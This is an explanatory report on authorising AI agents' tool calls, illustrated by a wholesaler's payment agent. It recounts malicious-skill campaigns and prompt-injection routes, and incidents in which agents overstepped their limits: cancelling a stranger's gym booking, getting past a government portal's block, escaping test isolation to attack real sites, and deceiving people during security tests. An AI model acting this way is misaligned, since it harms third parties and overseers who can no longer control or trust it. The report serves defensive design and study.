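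On 1 February 2026, Koi Security discovered a coordinated campaign to plant malicious skills there and named it ClawHavoc, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. Several organisations have since published counts of malicious skills, which differ widely. The Hacker News (2026) reported Koi's audit, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) covered the days around the discovery. Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, cites an estimate by Bitdefender. The highest figure is in *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026), which proposes a system for authorising tool calls.

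| Who counted | Malicious skills | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 341 | 12% of the 2,857 it audited | The Hacker News |
| Unnamed security researchers | More than 230, found from 27 January to 1 February | Not stated | ThaiCERT |
| Bitdefender | Not stated | About 17% of those it analysed in the first weeks | Unit 42 |
| Cisco, according to Uchibeke | 824 or more | About 20% of the registry | Uchibeke |

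The figure of 824 implies a registry of roughly 4,100 skills, so a larger registry may explain part of the difference from Koi's count. But the higher number is second-hand, and Uchibeke credits Cisco with documenting the campaign, while Antiy credits Koi with discovering it. Koi's 341 is safer to quote because it comes with the number of skills examined.

The attackers relied heavily on making their skills look legitimate. ThaiCERT describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trading systems and social media managers, with convincing documentation. Download counts were evidently a poor guide to safety, as OpenSourceMalware traced almost 7,000 downloads to a single account whose skills had become some of the most downloaded on ClawHub. The account gave some of its skills names that were misspellings of "ClawHub", and it published 28 versions of one automatic updater.

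The Hacker News reports that in 335 of Koi's 341 cases, the skill directed users to install a fake prerequisite that was actually Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Apple computers. The attack targeted the person setting up the assistant and needed no tool call by the agent, so a check on each tool call would have come too late. The missing safeguard was a check of the publisher and the software before installation.

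Other malicious skills do work through the agent. Uchibeke lists planted prompts, hidden connections that give an attacker remote control, and routines that steal access tokens. Unit 42 explains that such skills are so powerful because nothing separates a skill's logic from the agent's authority, so whoever controls the skill can act through sessions where the agent is already logged in. If the wholesaler's agent worked this way, a skill for reading PDF invoices could also pay them.

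### Supply-chain controls and their gaps

The controls against bad tools come mostly from ordinary software security. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions and verifying these regularly. Surapani and colleagues would also tie each approval to the tool's source and to a hash of its declared interface. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does.

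| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Unknown tools and look-alike names | A tool that deceived the reviewer, or that changed after approval |
| Pinned version | Automatic installation of a later release | New packages that the tool loads while running, and changes on a server that someone else operates |
| Hash of the description | Any change in the wording or the arguments | Changed code behind the same words, and wording that was misleading from the start |
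| Fresh review after each change | Harmful changes that a reviewer recognises | Changes that nobody detects, and those a hurried reviewer waves through |

The altered mail package and the poisoned VAT tool call for different controls. Pinning would have kept the wholesaler on the reviewed release of the mail package. Hashing the tool's description would not have helped, since the added line could work without changing the interface. With the VAT tool, both pinning and hashing would have preserved the bad description. Only a reviewer who read it and wondered why a VAT lookup should supply bank details would have caught the problem.

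Pinning also delays security fixes, because a release that repairs a hole has to wait for review like any other, and the company runs the faulty version in the meantime. If a supplier runs the tool on its own server, the customer has no copy to pin. The customer can detect changes to the tool's description, but has to rely on what the supplier says about the code.

Examining what a tool does, rather than what its developer has declared, closes some of these gaps. Surapani and colleagues point to two research systems that do this. AgenTRIM reconstructs a tool's interface from its code and records of its behaviour, and AgentBound derives permissions from an MCP server's source code. Either could expose a mismatch between a tool's description and its code, provided the buyer can obtain the code. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco have published a scanner that checks OpenClaw skills. A scanner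 is easy to run on thousands of packages, but like the injection filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, it offers less assurance against an attacker who can test against it.

An agent's approval can also become outdated when it gains new tools, even if each existing tool stays the same. An agent approved to read a calendar may later receive a mail tool and a payment tool, each of which the reviewer considers harmless. Surapani and colleagues call this tool-set drift and want every added tool to trigger a new decision about the whole agent. This is urgent for agents that install their own software, because their configuration may change within hours of approval. One proposal is to bind an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its current tools, instructions and model, so that any change invalidates the credentials until someone approves the new combination.

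These controls can verify that a tool is genuine and unchanged. The wholesaler's mailbox, supplier database and payment service could all pass these checks, and the agent could still use them to make a payment that nobody approved.

### Five payments of €4,900

The wholesaler requires approval for payments above €5,000, so a fraudster who wants €24,500 sends five invoices of €4,900 each. The payment service checks each invoice against the limit separately and pays all five, because each is €100 below it.

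The service checks separately that each of the five payments of 4,900 is at most 5,000, and all five pass. It never computes their sum, 24,500, which is the figure the wholesaler cares about. More generally, *n* payments, each within a limit *L*, can total up to *n* × *L*, so a limit on each payment doesn't cap the total unless something also restricts the number of payments.

Inspecting the fifth payment more strictly would not help if the inspection covers only that call. Its amount, account and credential may look exactly like those of a legitimate €4,900 payment, and the request does not show that four similar payments went out before it. To detect the pattern, the check needs a record of earlier calls and a rule for grouping them, such as payments to one account, for one order or within one week.

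A daily limit is the obvious addition, and Uchibeke's sample permissions for an agent allow $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Five payments of $4,900 total $24,500 and stay within both limits. The daily limit caps that day's loss by blocking a sixth payment of that size, but repeating the pattern over a five-day working week would move $122,500. Enforcing the daily limit also requires the total already paid that day, which an individual call doesn't contain. In Uchibeke's design, the rules give predictable results because they compare values in the call with fixed limits and use no outside state. Another component must therefore keep the running total and supply it with each call. It must also count payments still in progress, because otherwise two sub-agents could read the same total and together exceed the daily limit.

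Tightening the daily limit soon blocks legitimate payments, because a weekly payment run may include dozens of suppliers. A separate total for each supplier is more precise, though a fraudster can get around it by invoicing under several names. Five equal payments are sometimes correct, as when a supplier bills a large order in instalments. The wholesaler can use the totals to flag payments for a person to review, but whether those payments are authorised depends on what it ordered and received.

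### Reading, then sending

A chain of permitted calls can also leak a company's data. The wholesaler's agent needs to read supplier records, which include prices, and to write to suppliers. If it answers one supplier's question by quoting a competitor's prices, it has used each tool as permitted but disclosed information that no one meant to share. Planted text or a vague request from an employee could cause this.

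The supplier database checks that the agent may read the record, and the mail server checks that it may send a message. When the message reaches the mail server, nothing links it to the record any more. Surapani and colleagues use the same pair of actions, reading a sensitive file and then sending an email, to argue that authorisation must consider the sequence of calls as well as each individual call.

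Simple rules are only a partial fix. A ban on all outside mail would stop the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from asking suppliers anything. A list of approved recipients would keep out strangers but not the competitor in this example, which is itself a supplier and so on the list. Searching outgoing mail for text from the records would miss a summary that gives the same facts in new words. A reliable test would check whether the recipient may see the record the content came from, which requires the system to track where data came from as it passes through the model.

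### Knowledge assembled from permitted reads

A combination of permitted calls can reveal too much even when no message leaves the company. Database designers met this problem decades ago. Suppose a payroll system hides individual salaries but shows the total for any group of nine or more employees. Someone can request the total for ten employees and then for nine of them, both of which the rules allow, and subtract to learn the tenth person's salary.

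An agent can do something similar with much messier material. Surapani and colleagues mention a personal assistant that infers a relationship from someone's calendar, location, email and contacts, although no single source disclosed it. At the wholesaler, a clerk might ask the agent why deliveries from the packaging supplier have slowed. The agent could work out from falling orders, two disputed invoices and a few terse emails that management is about to drop the supplier. Permissions attached to records don't protect that fact, because no record contains it.

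The remedies used for databases are hard to apply to agents. A database can refuse a query that overlaps too much with earlier ones, or add small random errors to its totals, because the data are fixed and the questions are statistical. An agent draws on changing sources and reasons in ordinary language. Tracking the flow of data can show which sources contributed to an answer, but not what information the answer reveals.

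Surapani and colleagues rated ten families of security mechanism on whether they limit this kind of accumulation to what the task requires. Eight offered no help and two offered partial help, the weakest result for any of the seven requirements in their review. The ratings cover only the 89 sources they selected, so a solution may exist elsewhere. But the problem seems hard to solve with a new product alone, because combining sources is why people use agents, and any limit on it will also block some useful answers. For data that should clearly stay apart, the wholesaler could use separate agents with access to different records, but this only helps if those agents can't use one another's access.

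### Authority that does not shrink

Authority should narrow, or at least not grow, with each delegation. This rule can be written as *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀, where *A*₀ is the authority that the head of accounts gives for a task, *A*₁ is the main agent's share, *A*₂ is a sub-agent's share, and ⊆ means "is contained in". The rule fails in two common ways. The main agent may pass on its own credential with the subtask, so that a sub-agent assigned to read attachments can also pay invoices. Or the sub-agent may have its own credential that covers more than the task, and use it for any agent that sends a request.

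The second failure can undo the separation of permissions between agents. Suppose the wholesaler gives one agent access to mail and another access to payments, so that neither has both. If the payment agent accepts every request from the mail agent, anyone who can influence the mail agent can trigger payments, even though each agent stays within its own permissions.

Existing products do little to enforce the rule. Surapani and colleagues found from the documentation of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a cloud service for building agents, that administrators can control which agents may call which others. But the agent that receives the work runs under permissions granted to a role in advance, rather than a reduced share of the authority the user delegated. They also found no way to narrow authority from one agent to the next in MCP's authorisation rules. The problem is harder between companies, because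 if they have no common way to describe a task, the receiving company can't verify that the sender narrowed the authority. Researchers have proposed tokens that lose authority each time work is passed on, but tool servers would have to adopt them.

A compromised tool does the most damage where permissions do not narrow along a chain of calls, as another scenario in the guidance of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrates. A company runs an agent that sorts customer support tickets. It adds another firm's scheduling component without reviewing the component's privileges, and gives it broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps using permissions it obtained earlier and calls account functions that should require a new check each time. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the company's other agents, the attacker moves on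 to those that handle billing and refunds, and through them reaches customers' data and money. A supply-chain review could have identified the risk in the scheduling component before it was installed. After that, only a limit on what the support agent could obtain from the billing agent would have kept the attacker away from the refunds.

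## Agents that exceed their authority without an attacker

An agent can exceed its authority even when none of the emails it reads are malicious and every tool works as described. Sometimes the only limit is a sentence in the prompt, which works only as long as the model follows it. Sometimes the agent's credential gives it more access than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just the requester's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

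The goal itself can also be too loose. People tend to state the result they want without ruling out unacceptable ways of reaching it, because a human colleague would know to avoid them. An agent may then find a shortcut that technically achieves the goal but defeats its purpose, which the agencies call specification gaming. In their example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. An agent may also look for a way around a service's refusal, whereas a clerk would usually stop and ask.

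### An invoice that the bank rejects

All of these weaknesses can combine at the wholesaler. The agent has instructions in its system prompt to change supplier records only when accounts staff have confirmed the change, but the database accepts any change made with the agent's credential.

1. On Monday, the head of accounts tells the agent to have all of this week's supplier invoices paid by Friday. The instruction does not cover failed payments.
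2. On Thursday, the agent tries to pay a cleaning company €2,640. The bank rejects the payment because the account on file no longer exists.
3. The agent searches the mailbox for another account number and finds one in a genuine message that the cleaning company sent two years ago.
4. The agent overwrites the supplier record with this number. The database accepts the change.
5. The agent pays. The amount is under €5,000 and the account matches the altered record, so the payment service has no reason to refuse. But the cleaning company has changed hands since it sent the message, and the money goes to its former owner.
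6. The agent reports that it has paid all the invoices.

Nobody deceived the agent, so a filter for injected instructions would have found nothing. As in the fraud with the packaging supplier's account, the database did not require confirmation from accounts staff. The head of accounts could have told the agent to leave any failed payment alone and report it, which would have made the third step less likely. But that instruction would cover only one foreseeable problem, and no software would enforce it.

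### A stranger's place on a waiting list

In a similar case from Australia, an AI industry worker whom press reports call only Andrew asked an assistant to book him into a popular morning class at his gym. The assistant ran on OpenClaw, with Anthropic's Claude as its model. According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system and kicked someone*, which draws on a report by the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), the assistant booked the class months ahead, which the gym doesn't allow.

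Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and he asked the assistant whether he could move up. It cancelled the place of the person at the top of the list and told him he was now third. When he asked it to undo the cancellation, it could not.

Andrew had authorised a booking and asked a question about the list, but he had not authorised the removal of another member and had no authority to do so. The gym's website showed members limits that the system behind it did not enforce, and nothing checked whether a cancellation came from the member who had made the booking, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation to Help Its*. Security specialists cited in Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* compare the flaw to a common weakness called broken object level authorisation, in which a service fails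 to check whether a user may change a particular person's data.

The assistant told Andrew about the cancellation immediately, but the press accounts do not mention anyone telling the member who lost the place. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued an alert on 11 August, the day after ABC's report, that classed the behaviour as specification gaming. It advised people to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users. The alert relies on ABC's report, so it does not independently confirm the story, which rests on Andrew's account and the assistant's messages.

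### Non-public files on a Medicare portal

The best-documented case began on 18 June 2026. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines, in what the company described to ITPro as an internal evaluation (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*). The agent used a portal that gives researchers aggregate statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It was allowed to read what the portal published, but when the portal blocked its access to certain information, it bypassed the block and opened non-public files.

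In an email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, OpenAI later said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, according to the email quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Even a small test file matters, because a research task gives an agent no reason to write to someone else's server.

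Checks failed at both the portal and OpenAI. The portal did not reliably enforce its refusals, even against a visitor without an account or password. At OpenAI, no control outside the model stopped the agent when it moved from requesting statistics to working around a block. Information Age describes the agent as an internal one without the typical safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

People did not find out for months. The dates below are in Australian time, and it was already 19 June there when the agent reached the files.

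| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
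| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The government makes it public | 97 |

OpenAI found the access only by searching through billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification validating the facts. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

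At an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the breach "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might not have come to light without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that OpenAI had by then informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. It was spending over US$500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents.

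The later findings also undercut Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles's statement in September that the agents' contact with three other government sites was entirely normal. One of those sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before it turned to the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's timeline, which uses documents the government released on 23 November. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government sites, some of it non-public.

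Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* notes that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November but had not released the full report. Much of what the public knows about the agent's actions therefore still comes from OpenAI.

### Security tests that reached real targets

Two incidents in July arose from security tests, in which an agent's task is to break into a system the testers have set up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models it was testing with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI realised that its models were responsible on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion.

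*Incident Report*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the other incident. AISI had authorised agents to attack simulated networks and to use the internet to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

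The evaluation had no controls on what the agents could do on the internet and no real-time monitoring. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

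The rate of nine runs in 43, about 21%, is not reliable even for this test. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

### What the tests reveal about ordinary use

To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous behaviour. The public cannot get the models in this configuration. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood that their actions were real and how far they believed they were in a fictional exercise. The counts therefore cannot be used to predict how often a payment agent will overstep its task.

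Some test environments were faulty. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models, mistakenly left a test connected to the internet. The target's made-up name matched a real domain, and the model exploited a real website as if it were part of the exercise, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026). The model was pursuing the task as its testers had set it, so the case is better evidence of a badly built test than of an agent that ignores limits.

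Yet the unusual conditions are less reassuring than they seem. Filters that look for cyberattacks would have little to detect in the payment to the cleaning company's former owner, because it involved only an ordinary change to a record and an ordinary transfer. A prompt error also doesn't explain everything AISI saw, since some agents went beyond their task even though they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

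Impossible tasks also occur outside laboratories. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. During the incident, agents discussed tasks with one another without permission, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. In an accounts department, an impossible task may be an ordinary instruction to pay into a closed account.

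The Medicare case is closer to everyday use. The agent ran with reduced safeguards, but its task was ordinary desk research and nobody had asked it to attack anything. The gym booking happened outside any test, with software anyone can install, though it is a single case.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides some wider evidence. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It documents 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. The problem is evidently not confined to one developer, but calculating the rate of incidents would also require the number of tasks the agents performed.

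The Medicare case does not look much like a publicity stunt, because Services Australia's own staff confirmed the weakness, and OpenAI had to apologise publicly and answer to a parliamentary inquiry. Pinsent Masons reports that some commentators suspect the July incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products, and Engadget raises a similar suspicion about stories like the gym booking.

### Faulty access controls or persistent agents

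Older security practice would have prevented much of this. If the gym's system had followed Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation, it would have checked that every cancellation came from the member who held the place, and it would have refused the assistant's request. The Medicare portal was a legacy system, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and the minister responsible asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but not in this one.

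The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic drew a similar lesson from its own incidents and called for stronger shared standards for building and securing test environments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want organisations to manage agent security within established cyber security frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline.

This reading is useful in practice because it points to a specific repair in each case, but often someone else has to make that repair. Andrew could not fix the gym's software, and OpenAI could not fix the government's portal. Bill Simpson-Young, chief executive of the Gradient Institute, an Australian AI safety research organisation, told ABC that the internet runs on software with holes, and that this arrangement breaks down when capable agents operate at scale and speed. A weakness that few people would look for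 becomes more serious when an agent can find it while doing a routine task.

Access controls also don't explain why the agents tried to exceed their authority. AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence. The agent kept looking for ways to achieve a hard objective, and it deceived people without being told to. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

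OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in its security tests. If so, tighter access controls would limit what a persistent agent can achieve but would not make it less persistent.

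More careful prompts would not help much either. Engadget asks whether Andrew should have requested a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". AISI had not told its agents to keep away from real people, because such instructions had seemed unnecessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make them act as people intend.

In AISI's counts, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs. This does not support the strongest version of this view, that any system that pursues goals will overstep. The five models may have been better trained or may have lacked the ability to overstep, and the counts cannot distinguish between these explanations. Still, the difference between models suggests that developers may be able to reduce the tendency.

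Weak access controls mostly explain the actions that succeeded, while persistence mostly explains the attempts, including those that a human maintainer stopped. A company that deploys an agent has far more control over the agent's access than over its training, so it makes sense to start with access. But software can enforce only the limits that someone has turned into rules. If the wholesaler's database had refused the new account number, the agent could still have used the mail tool to promise the cleaning company compensation for late payment. Nobody had authorised that, and no rule about bank accounts would have prevented it.

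An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine therefore argues that an agent whose request is blocked should not look for another route unless that change is visible and subject to control. Under this rule, the wholesaler's agent would pause work on the cleaning company's invoice as soon as the bank rejected the payment, and tell the head of accounts why.

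## Checking every tool call outside the model

The wholesaler could tell its agent to stop work on an invoice whenever the bank rejects a payment, but the model might not follow the instruction. An enforcement point outside the model works whether or not the model follows it. Surapani and colleagues see a use for better-trained models alongside the enforcement point, because such models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but training leaves no record of why an action went ahead.

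### How a call becomes a decision

Suppose the model proposes to pay the packaging supplier €3,180.

1. The host intercepts the call. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke uses a hook for this, a piece of code that the host runs before every tool call and that holds the call until a decision comes back.
2. The enforcement point puts the arguments into a standard form. A model might write the amount as "3,180" or "3.180", and a program that misreads the separator would compare €3.18 with the €5,000 limit. The payment tool must then receive the standardised values, or the bank might act on something that nobody checked.
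3. The enforcement point looks up the facts that the decision needs, such as whether the task is still running and whether the goods arrived.
4. It evaluates the policy, a set of rules that the wholesaler wrote beforehand, against the call and these facts.
5. It allows the call, refuses it or escalates it, which means that the call waits for a person.
6. It records the call, the rule that applied and the decision.

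The facts in the third step have to come from systems that the agent cannot alter. Otherwise, a deceived model could supply false information that gets its own call approved.

In Uchibeke's design, each refusal includes a reason the agent can pass on to the user, such as a recipient missing from the approved list. If the authorisation service is unavailable or has no policy for a tool, the hook refuses the call. This "fail-closed" rule also stops legitimate payments during an outage, but allowing calls during an outage would let an attacker bypass the check by taking the service offline.

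### A policy for the payment run

A short policy for the wholesaler's weekly run could look like this. The rules are checked from top to bottom, and the first one that matches applies.

```
any tool
    REFUSE    if someone has cancelled the task or its end date has passed

read_mail, read_supplier_record
    ALLOW

change_supplier_record (supplier, field, new value)
    ALLOW     if accounts staff have confirmed this field and value

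pay_invoice (invoice, account, amount)
    REFUSE    if the wholesaler has already paid the invoice
    REFUSE    if no order and delivery match the invoice and amount
    REFUSE    if account differs from the supplier's last confirmed account
    ESCALATE  if amount > 5,000
    ESCALATE  if amount + payments to this supplier in past 7 days > 10,000
    ALLOW

everything else
    REFUSE
```

| Proposed call | What the enforcement point finds | Decision |
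|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 2291, €3,180, to the packaging supplier's account | Goods arrived; a clerk confirmed the account in March; no other payments this week | Allow |
| Change the packaging supplier's bank account to a number from an email | Accounts staff have not confirmed the number | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 2304, €7,400, to a shelving supplier | Goods arrived and the account matches, but the amount is above €5,000 | Escalate |

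The rule behind the second refusal would have prevented both the packaging fraud and the payment to the cleaning company's former owner, without requiring the software to judge whether an email is truthful.

The last confirmed account must be stored outside the supplier record, because the agent can write to that record. The rule on weekly totals would send the third of five €4,900 payments to a person, even if each payment had a matching delivery. The agent cannot send mail during the run, so a clerk has to write to a supplier about an unclear invoice.

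### Why an earlier "allow" is not enough

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit a stale "allow" decision. In their customer-support scenario, the attacker uses such stored decisions to reach customers' accounts through a compromised scheduling component.

A fresh check could have compared each account change with the open support tickets and refused changes that no customer had requested, even if it did not detect the compromise. The start-up check could not make that comparison because the tickets did not exist yet. The wholesaler's policy also needs current facts, because the goods may arrive or a clerk may pay an invoice by hand between calls.

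### Where to put the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The assistant proposes to read the salary and then send an email. The enforcement point refuses both calls because the user delegated only calendar reading and because the request came from untrusted content. It would refuse them even if it did not detect that the invitation was malicious.

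The outcome depends on where the check runs. A check in the mail tool can detect that the recipient is outside the company, but it cannot distinguish this message from one the user requested. A gateway in front of the mail service has a similar problem, so it may have to either block all outside mail or let this message through. Software that coordinates the agent's steps can link the email to the invitation, but it has no effect if a sub-agent reaches the mail service by another route.

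Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several enforcement points. A check closer to the model can use more information about the task, but one closer to the resource is harder to bypass. The wholesaler could run its full policy in the host and have the bank refuse transfers to any account not on a list that only accounts staff can edit. The bank's check would be much cruder, but it would still work if someone took over the host.

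### A test with a $5,000 prize

Uchibeke tested this kind of check in a public game called Vault, where players tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. By March 2026, the game had recorded 4,437 authorisation decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest of its five levels, where the policy accepted any recipient and set high limits, players succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%). The model never proposed a transfer in 202 attempts, and the policy refused only five of the rest. On the hardest level, which carried the $5,000 prize, all 879 attempts failed.

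The results support the claim that persuading a model achieves nothing if software refuses the resulting call. They are much weaker evidence of how well a usable policy would work. Uchibeke describes the hardest level's policy as having no capabilities and a $0 limit, and a policy that refuses everything will have no breaches. The comparison does not measure how many legitimate transfers would have gone through. Players also chose their own levels, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software.

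A fairer test would use a policy that permits real work, and would count both the attacks that succeed and the legitimate tasks that fail. Uchibeke cites a result closer to this from PCAS, another system that checks actions against fixed rules. PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models.

### Credentials that can only lose authority

A service can enforce some limits itself if the agent's credential carries them. Macaroons are tokens that work this way. Any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that computes a short code from a key and a text. Nobody can compute the code without the key or recover the key from the code.

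Suppose the payment service creates a token for the weekly run with its secret key *K*, and two parties then pass the token on.

- Start: *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, "supplier payments"). The wholesaler receives *t*₀.
- First hop: *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most €5,000 each, until Friday"). The main agent receives the caveat and *t*₁.
- Second hop: *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "invoice 2291 only, within ten minutes"). The payment sub-agent receives both caveats and *t*₂.

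When the sub-agent presents its token, the payment service recomputes the chain from *K*, compares the result with *t*₂ and checks the payment against both caveats. To delete the second caveat, the sub-agent would need *t*₁, which it cannot compute from *t*₂. The sub-agent's authority is therefore always contained in the main agent's, as the rule *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁ ⊆ *A*₀ requires.

Biscuit tokens work similarly but express restrictions as small logical rules. They also use public-key signatures, so a service can verify a token without holding the secret used to create it.

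OAuth, the standard MCP relies on, has two relevant extensions. Rich Authorization Requests let a program request a token limited to specific details, such as one amount and one payee. Token exchange lets a service swap the token it received for one it can use with the next service on the user's behalf. The authorisation server's rules determine whether the new token has narrower permissions, and Surapani and colleagues do not credit the OAuth family with reducing authority at each step.

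All of these methods require a receiving service that can check the restrictions. A bank without access to delivery records cannot enforce a caveat such as "only for packaging that arrived". A narrow credential can also contain a wrong restriction. If a fraudster's email deceives the main agent, the agent may write the fraudster's account number into the caveat, and the payment service will then pay only that account. Preventing this requires a check on where the account number came from.

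### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its provenance and keeps that label attached when a program copies or combines the data. A policy can then block sensitive actions that depend on data with the wrong label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of label.

An integrity label records whether outsiders could have influenced the data. If the agent combines a trusted order with an untrusted email, the result is untrusted. Under the basic policy, an agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if both the choice of tool and its arguments come from trusted data.

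A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If the agent combines two sources, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose the packaging supplier and the accounts staff may see the packaging prices, while a competing supplier and the accounts staff may see the competitor's prices. Only the accounts staff may then read a comparison of the two. The agent may send a text only if every recipient is a permitted reader, so the mail tool would block it from sending the comparison to either supplier, even if the agent had rewritten every sentence.

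Language models complicate the method because nobody can reliably determine which parts of the input influenced which parts of the output. The safe assumption is that everything the model has read influences everything it writes afterwards. Once the wholesaler's agent had read a single outside email, all its later calls would count as untrusted, and the policy would block every payment. The main research designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

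### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known of these designs, CaMeL, in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

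For one invoice from the packaging supplier, the plan might look like this:

```
mail    = read_mail("latest invoice from the packaging supplier")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("find the invoice number and amount", mail)
record  = read_supplier_record("packaging supplier")
pay_invoice(invoice.number, record.bank_account, invoice.amount)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before the interpreter fetches the email. The interpreter then gives the email to the quarantined model, which returns a number and an amount, and stores these values in variables that the privileged model never sees. If the email contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank account, that instruction cannot be carried out, because no line of the program changes the account and the quarantined model has no tool that could. This protects the control flow, meaning which actions the agent takes and in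 what order.

A fraudster could still influence the data by getting the quarantined model to return €4,980 instead of €3,180. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value to record its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their labels. The wholesaler's policy could require any amount taken from an email to match the amount on the order. The agent could then use the email to find the right order, but would pay only the amount on that order.

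*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks with planted instructions, while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Unlike a filter trained to recognise attacks, the interpreter does not become easier to get past when an attacker improves the wording.

The protection has limits even when it works as designed. If the plan includes summarising an email, the email can distort the summary. The plan can branch depending on what the agent finds, but a message cannot add new steps. The design therefore doesn't support an instruction such as "do whatever the supplier asks in its latest email", because the supplier's words would have to determine the plan.

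### FIDES and the price of its guarantee

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) lets the planning model work step by step and see trusted results. It hides a result in a variable only when showing it would lower the conversation's trust level. The planner can pass the variable to a tool by name, or query a quarantined model about it, fixing the form of the answer in advance. A yes-or-no answer carries only one bit, too little for a planted instruction, so a policy can let the planner see whether an email disputes an invoice without showing it the email.

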